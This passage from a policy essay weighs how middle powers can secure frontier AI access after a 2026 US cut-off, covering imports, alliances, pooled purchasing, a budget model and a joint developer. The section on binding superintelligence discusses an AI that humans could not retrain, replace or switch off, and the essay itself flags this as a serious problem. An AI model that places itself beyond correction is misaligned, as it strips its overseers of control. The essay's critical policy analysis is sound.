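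South Korea would have to act soon to get the best terms. SK Hynix and Micron both plan to open large new memory factories from 2027, including a Micron factory in Idaho. If those factories end the shortage, losing South Korean suppliers would hurt American buyers less.

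## Rival strategies proposed for middle powers

South Korea can bargain with memory chips while the shortage lasts, but most middle powers supply nothing that American AI companies need as badly. These countries have to choose what to buy, build and negotiate. Policy writers have given them conflicting advice, mainly because the writers expect different futures. Some recommend importing American models and using them well, while others want middle powers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an AI developer of their own.

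### Four possible futures

Winter-Levy and colleagues sort these futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. They call the four resulting scenarios Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. More compute keeps producing big improvements, and developers learn to stop rivals from distilling their models. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, so the gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. Washington then has the means and a strong reason to restrict the best models. Allies may win special access for their government agencies, but the public does not get the most powerful systems. Some middle powers may find that their best protection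 is a position in the supply chain.

If the best AI models are only slightly more useful than other models, a country would gain more from helping its hospitals and factories use AI well than from securing the best ones. If the gap is large but progress is slow, the country would at least have time to negotiate or build an alternative.

The two variables are linked, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose open-weight models always trail the best closed ones by four months. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as open ones can. If it doubles every two months, they can handle tasks four times as long, so the premium is much larger even though the delay is the same.

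Since nobody knows which future will arrive, Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open and protect themselves against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty, because Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Taiwan is a favorable example, though, since governments have also backed many industries that failed.

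### Import the best models

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, provided they have a reliable supply of it. In a separate essay on importing AI, Leicht warns that second-best models may not be enough. Firms that use them could lose customers to better-equipped rivals, officials could be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges, and cyber defenders could face attackers with stronger tools.

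Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions too fragile, because young AI companies often change their prices and products. He proposes "compute for access" agreements, in which a country helps a developer build data centres and the developer guarantees terms of access for the country's government and businesses. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he added that the country should demand that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale there.

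Leicht distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI. First, a supplier might raise its prices, so buyers should be able to switch models easily. Second, a supplier might run short of computing power and serve other customers first. Importers can't stockpile AI services as they can oil, so they need several suppliers in different places and some data centres at home. Third, a supplier might cut a country off completely. Leicht thinks no affordable policy removes this last risk, but a country could limit the damage with secure domestic computers for national security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally.

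A government that wants data centres should concentrate on approving them quickly. The Carnegie Endowment calculated in June 2026 that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than if its electricity price doubled. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost and sell for similar prices worldwide, so cheap land or labour makes little difference.

The June cut-off exposed the main weakness of this strategy, which is that a developer cannot promise to supply what Washington forbids. The Commerce Department's letter covered supply to any location outside the United States, so a data centre in Toronto would have lost Fable 5 too. Leicht's answer in the interview is to sign deals with companies rather than with the US government. Nvidia or Anthropic would then have investments abroad to protect and would lobby for exemptions. That might make a ban shorter or less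 likely, but Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours despite its commercial interest in foreign customers. During a ban, the country could still run open-weight models in the data centres.

### Align with one great power

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies. A country can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share resources with other countries, or hedge. Chatham House thinks that none of them guarantees full sovereignty but that each can give a country some control over how it uses AI.

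Aligning with a superpower is the fastest strategy. A junior partner gets the most advanced technology without paying to develop it or combining systems from many suppliers. Chatham House says alignment can be the most rational choice for a country with serious security threats or little technical capacity. In return, the partner may have to adopt the superpower's standards and values, and it has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

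Canada's experience suggests that alignment may not secure access. Canada was a close American ally in June 2026, but the order treated Canadian and Chinese citizens the same. The Emirates did better with a specific deal over chips and data centres than Canada did with decades of close alliance. A country already committed to one side also has little more to offer that side.

Countries that are not committed to either the United States or China can try to deal with both. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as one of the "swing countries" that benefit from American and Chinese investment, but also as in a "very precarious spot". Leicht accepts that playing the two sides against each other may suit some governments, though he thinks the United States should remain the world's preferred partner. Japan or the Netherlands would put their American military protection at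 risk if they moved seriously towards China.

### Keep enough power to bind superintelligence

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published an essay that plans for a more extreme future. It predicts that American companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), and that the United States might then produce 99 per cent of the world's output. It proposes that middle powers first preserve as much economic and military strength as they can, then use it to make sure nobody can turn superintelligence against them.

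In the first stage, middle powers would support the United States against China in return for access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American firms get, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would host data centres, buy shares in the leading developers and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive for those companies. They would also invest in factories, robots and batteries, which become more valuable as AI improves.

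Access to frontier AI alone might keep middle powers prosperous. AI needs factories, workers, expert knowledge and trusted brands to create most of its economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several developers compete on price, the owners of those resources could keep much of the gain. Competition has already lowered the price of using models, but it would protect foreign buyers much less if the US government restricted all American suppliers at once.

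The plan depends on a threat to work with China if the United States refuses access, ultimately by selling chips and chipmaking equipment there. The author concedes that governments are far from considering this today. The threat would also be hard to carry out while ASML depends on American parts. Another proposal, that allies insist on being able to destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access, is even less believable. A country that depends on American troops could not easily persuade anyone that it would attack the United States over access to AI.

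The second stage would require developers to build superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States or China crush other countries. The United States could still grow much richer than its allies, but it could not use the technology to attack them. The essay identifies a serious problem with this, which is that the promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. That means permanently giving military and political power to an AI. Inspectors would also have to check that no group of people or other AI systems could ever overpower it, a task the essay compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

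One proposal is for middle powers to begin now with smaller demands, because they lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. They could ask to see the rules that developers set for models used by the US government, and press for military AI that complies with international law. Even this would be difficult, because the Pentagon refused two contractual limits from an American supplier and has less reason to accept limits from Canada or the United Kingdom.

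### Share costs and keep a fallback

Brookings proposes a more modest plan. It accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that a group of them can preserve some choice by pooling selected layers of the technology and some public purchasing. They would concentrate on critical and regulated uses such as health care, where reliability and legal control can matter more than having the best model.

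Suppose ten governments each spend $40 million a year on AI for their tax offices and hospitals. None is an important customer on its own, but a joint contract worth $400 million a year might persuade a developer to give notice before withdrawing a model. It could also pay for an open-weight alternative that all ten could run. The governments would have difficulty agreeing on what to buy, because Canada would want to support Cohere and France Mistral, while Japan might prefer to stay close to American suppliers. The US government might also object, given its draft warning to Pax Silica members about joining rival groups.

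Leicht warns that protecting a domestic supplier may force a government's own agencies and firms to use worse products. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting logging into a domestic substitute for Zoom, then make a phone call instead. Joint purchasing could avoid this if governments let American companies compete and judged every product by the same tests.

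Woodward and Rogoyski combine negotiated guarantees of access with an open-weight fallback. They think a country with little AI capacity could afford the following, based on rough estimates:

| What the country would control | Approximate cost | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
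| Its own data, with legal powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Global developers neglect local users |
| Model testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge or operate the technology |

These sums would cover sensitive government work but not a whole economy. They are far below the cost of training a frontier model, and the first item would have helped in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own copies of open-weight models and enough computers to run them, because a website or cloud service could stop offering the models.

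Governments could restrict the fallback as well. In July 2026, reports that Washington might limit access to Chinese open-weight models led an association representing 179 start-up founders and companies to write to the administration. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then argued in a published statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. In either case, a stored copy would become what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity", still working but gradually falling behind the models attackers use.

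### Dividing a limited budget

A government that wants computers, local models and skilled staff has to decide how much to spend on each. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) treat this as an economic planning problem. Both work at the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity.

In one model, a government divides a fixed budget among data, compute, models and norms (fitting AI to local languages and values). Spending has diminishing returns. For example, if the government spends x on compute, its compute capacity is 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how effective the spending is. This capacity levels off towards 1 as x grows. Having both data and compute also increases the country's control over models. The country's sovereignty score, S, is a weighted sum of its four capacities.

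The government separately chooses its openness to foreign technology and partners, O, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full connection. It tries to maximise:

W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the weight it puts on sovereignty, g and k determine the benefits of openness, and λp is the cost of depending on foreigners. The solution gives two rules:

1. Divide the money so that the last dollar adds the same amount to sovereignty in every area.
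2. Increase openness until the benefit of a little more equals the added cost of dependence. This gives O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a country has $1 billion to divide between compute and models and values them equally. Spending on compute is twice as effective, so with spending measured in billions of dollars, a is 2 for compute and 1 for models. Ignoring how compute helps models, the first rule requires 2e^(−2x) = e^(−(1−x)), where x is spending on compute. This makes x about 0.56, so the country spends $560 million on compute and $440 million on models. Another $10 million would then raise either capacity by about 0.65 percentage points. If the country already had good data that made compute more useful for its models, compute should get a larger share.

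If α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and λp is 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If a cut-off like the one in June made the government twice as worried about dependence, λp would rise to 1 and the best level would fall to 0.25. The country should then become much less open, but isolating itself would make sense only if λp reached 2.

All these numbers are invented, and a real government would struggle to measure any of them. The formula also treats spending and openness as separate choices, but much of the $560 million would go to Nvidia and increase the country's dependence on the United States.

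The assumption of diminishing returns, which matters even more, implies that half the money buys more than half the benefit. This is plausible for public computers or translation tools, where the first few meet the most urgent needs. It may be completely wrong for a frontier developer, because half the necessary budget could produce a model that nobody needs.

### Build a frontier developer together

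Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, takes that view. He thinks a middle-power project should either have enough money to reach the frontier or not try, and puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
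| Buying existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Using supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American AI agents that write code | 3 |

Leicht stresses that these are informed guesses. The C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise is about 1 per cent of the total. In the June interview, he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would make it roughly $600 billion now.

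No single country could pay for a frontier AI developer or withstand American pressure. Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later, since they may prefer to make their own deals with Washington. The developer would run like a private company, with leaders chosen for their research ability. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. Members would commit most of their money and other resources at the start so that nobody could easily leave. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after launch.

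The coalition's developer would need American chips, and Washington could refuse to export them. The members would therefore threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and other supplies. Leicht thinks this would work better than a threat made to regain access to a model, because the coalition would only be asking the United States to keep allowing chip sales. Nvidia would also have a strong reason to support the project in Washington, because it wants more customers. But the members would be using their best leverage for a developer that might fail.

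Leicht himself does not expect it to happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow enormous sums for a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back, while voters were becoming more hostile to AI. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best on its subject but worries it could become an excuse to do nothing.

The essay is least convincing when it dismisses cheaper developers that aim to stay a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that they would be inadequate if the United States locked up the best models and unnecessary otherwise. The June cut-off fits neither case, because it was brief and a slightly weaker substitute could have done most everyday work. In his essay on imports, Leicht had suggested that European allies might keep a company like Mistral as a shared fallback for a cut-off.

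### Press for limits on superintelligence

Middle powers could also try to stop the race instead of joining it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that, without international coordination to prevent dangerous AI, access to AI would overwhelmingly determine which countries had power. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best system can improve it fastest, so its lead keeps growing until other countries can no longer resist it. If that is right, hosting data centres or buying shares would only delay a middle power's loss of influence, while an agreement binding both superpowers could prevent it.

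Forethought's author also wants middle powers to demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but thinks a pause would be temporary because somebody would eventually build superintelligence. Leicht objects in the interview that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because American strategy relies on being first with advanced AI while China is still catching up on chips. Washington would therefore want something in return, and Beijing would have little reason to offer it.

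Leicht also considers a "superintelligence ban" too vague to enforce, because governments would have to agree on when a system counted as superintelligent. He would rather ban closed loops in which AI systems develop their own successors, since the process could become too fast for governments to monitor. Inspectors could at least look for this specific way of doing research, but they would need permission to enter the data centres of the few companies where it takes place. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most governments already cannot keep up with AI.

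Middle powers would have more to bargain with if Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment were part of the coalition. The coalition could then keep supplying only the countries that accepted inspections. Its members would have to act against American and Chinese buyers at the same time, which is more than they have managed in disputes with either country.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

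Any agreement to limit superintelligence would need the support of the United States and China, which have begun discussing AI without the middle powers. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November at a summit in Shenzhen, which Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also attended.

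The two governments described the results differently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.

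In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman called the summit inconsequential and chilling. He thinks American and Chinese dominance of AI will worsen smaller countries' existing dependence. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), Vashistha similarly complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

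The dialogue and the incident channel are bilateral, so Canada or Japan would hear about a dangerous incident only if one of the two superpowers, or the company involved, chose to tell them. A middle power could ask Washington to pass on such warnings, which is a much smaller request than asking for a seat at the talks. Britain might have something to offer in return, because its AI Security Institute can test models that the two governments are worried about.

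### How fast do open-weight models catch up?

Leicht differs from Woodward and Rogoyski on the importance of open-weight models, partly because they disagree about how useful those models will remain. In June, Leicht put them about four months behind the best closed models and expected the gap to grow. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the release of Kimi K3 in July, think the gap can close quickly for general use but remains significant in cyber operations.

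The British institute's tests support both descriptions. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack called The Last Ones only three months after the first closed model did, which suggests a short delay. But it succeeded far less often than the best closed models of the time. The institute's December results from a harder network covered only OpenAI's models, so they cannot show how far an open-weight model would get.

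Leicht expects the delay to lengthen. Followers learn by using the best models and distilling their answers, so they have much less to copy if a developer gives its best model only to American agencies and selected companies. Leading developers can also use their strongest coding agents to speed up their own research. Kimi K3 is some evidence against the first point, because Moonshot made rapid progress even though Anthropic had kept Mythos off general sale since April. But Moonshot may have learned from other American models that were on sale, and a single release is weak evidence about the next few years.

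Following the leading AI developers is getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a developer that matches a model one year late would need only about 35 per cent of the original computing power. But leading developers use the same improvements to build stronger models, and they also spend more each year, so followers can remain unable to match the newest models even as last year's capabilities keep getting cheaper.

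How much a four-month delay matters depends on the work. It might make no difference to a tax office that takes two years to install new software. Leicht gives a similar example from manufacturing, where a company that learns of a new material a few months late may still need 24 months to get a product off the line. The delay matters more in cyber defence, because an attacker can use a new method the day it becomes available. Cyber agencies therefore have the most to gain from guaranteed access to the best closed models.

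The value of that guarantee depends on how likely the United States is to cut off foreign customers. Leicht's import plan assumes that American companies' interests will usually keep those customers connected, while his case for a joint developer assumes that no commercial interest can reliably restrain the president. The June order showed that Washington would cut off its allies, and its reversal after eighteen days showed that a cut-off could be brief. One episode is too little evidence to justify spending $500 billion, but enough to justify the much smaller cost of keeping a fallback.
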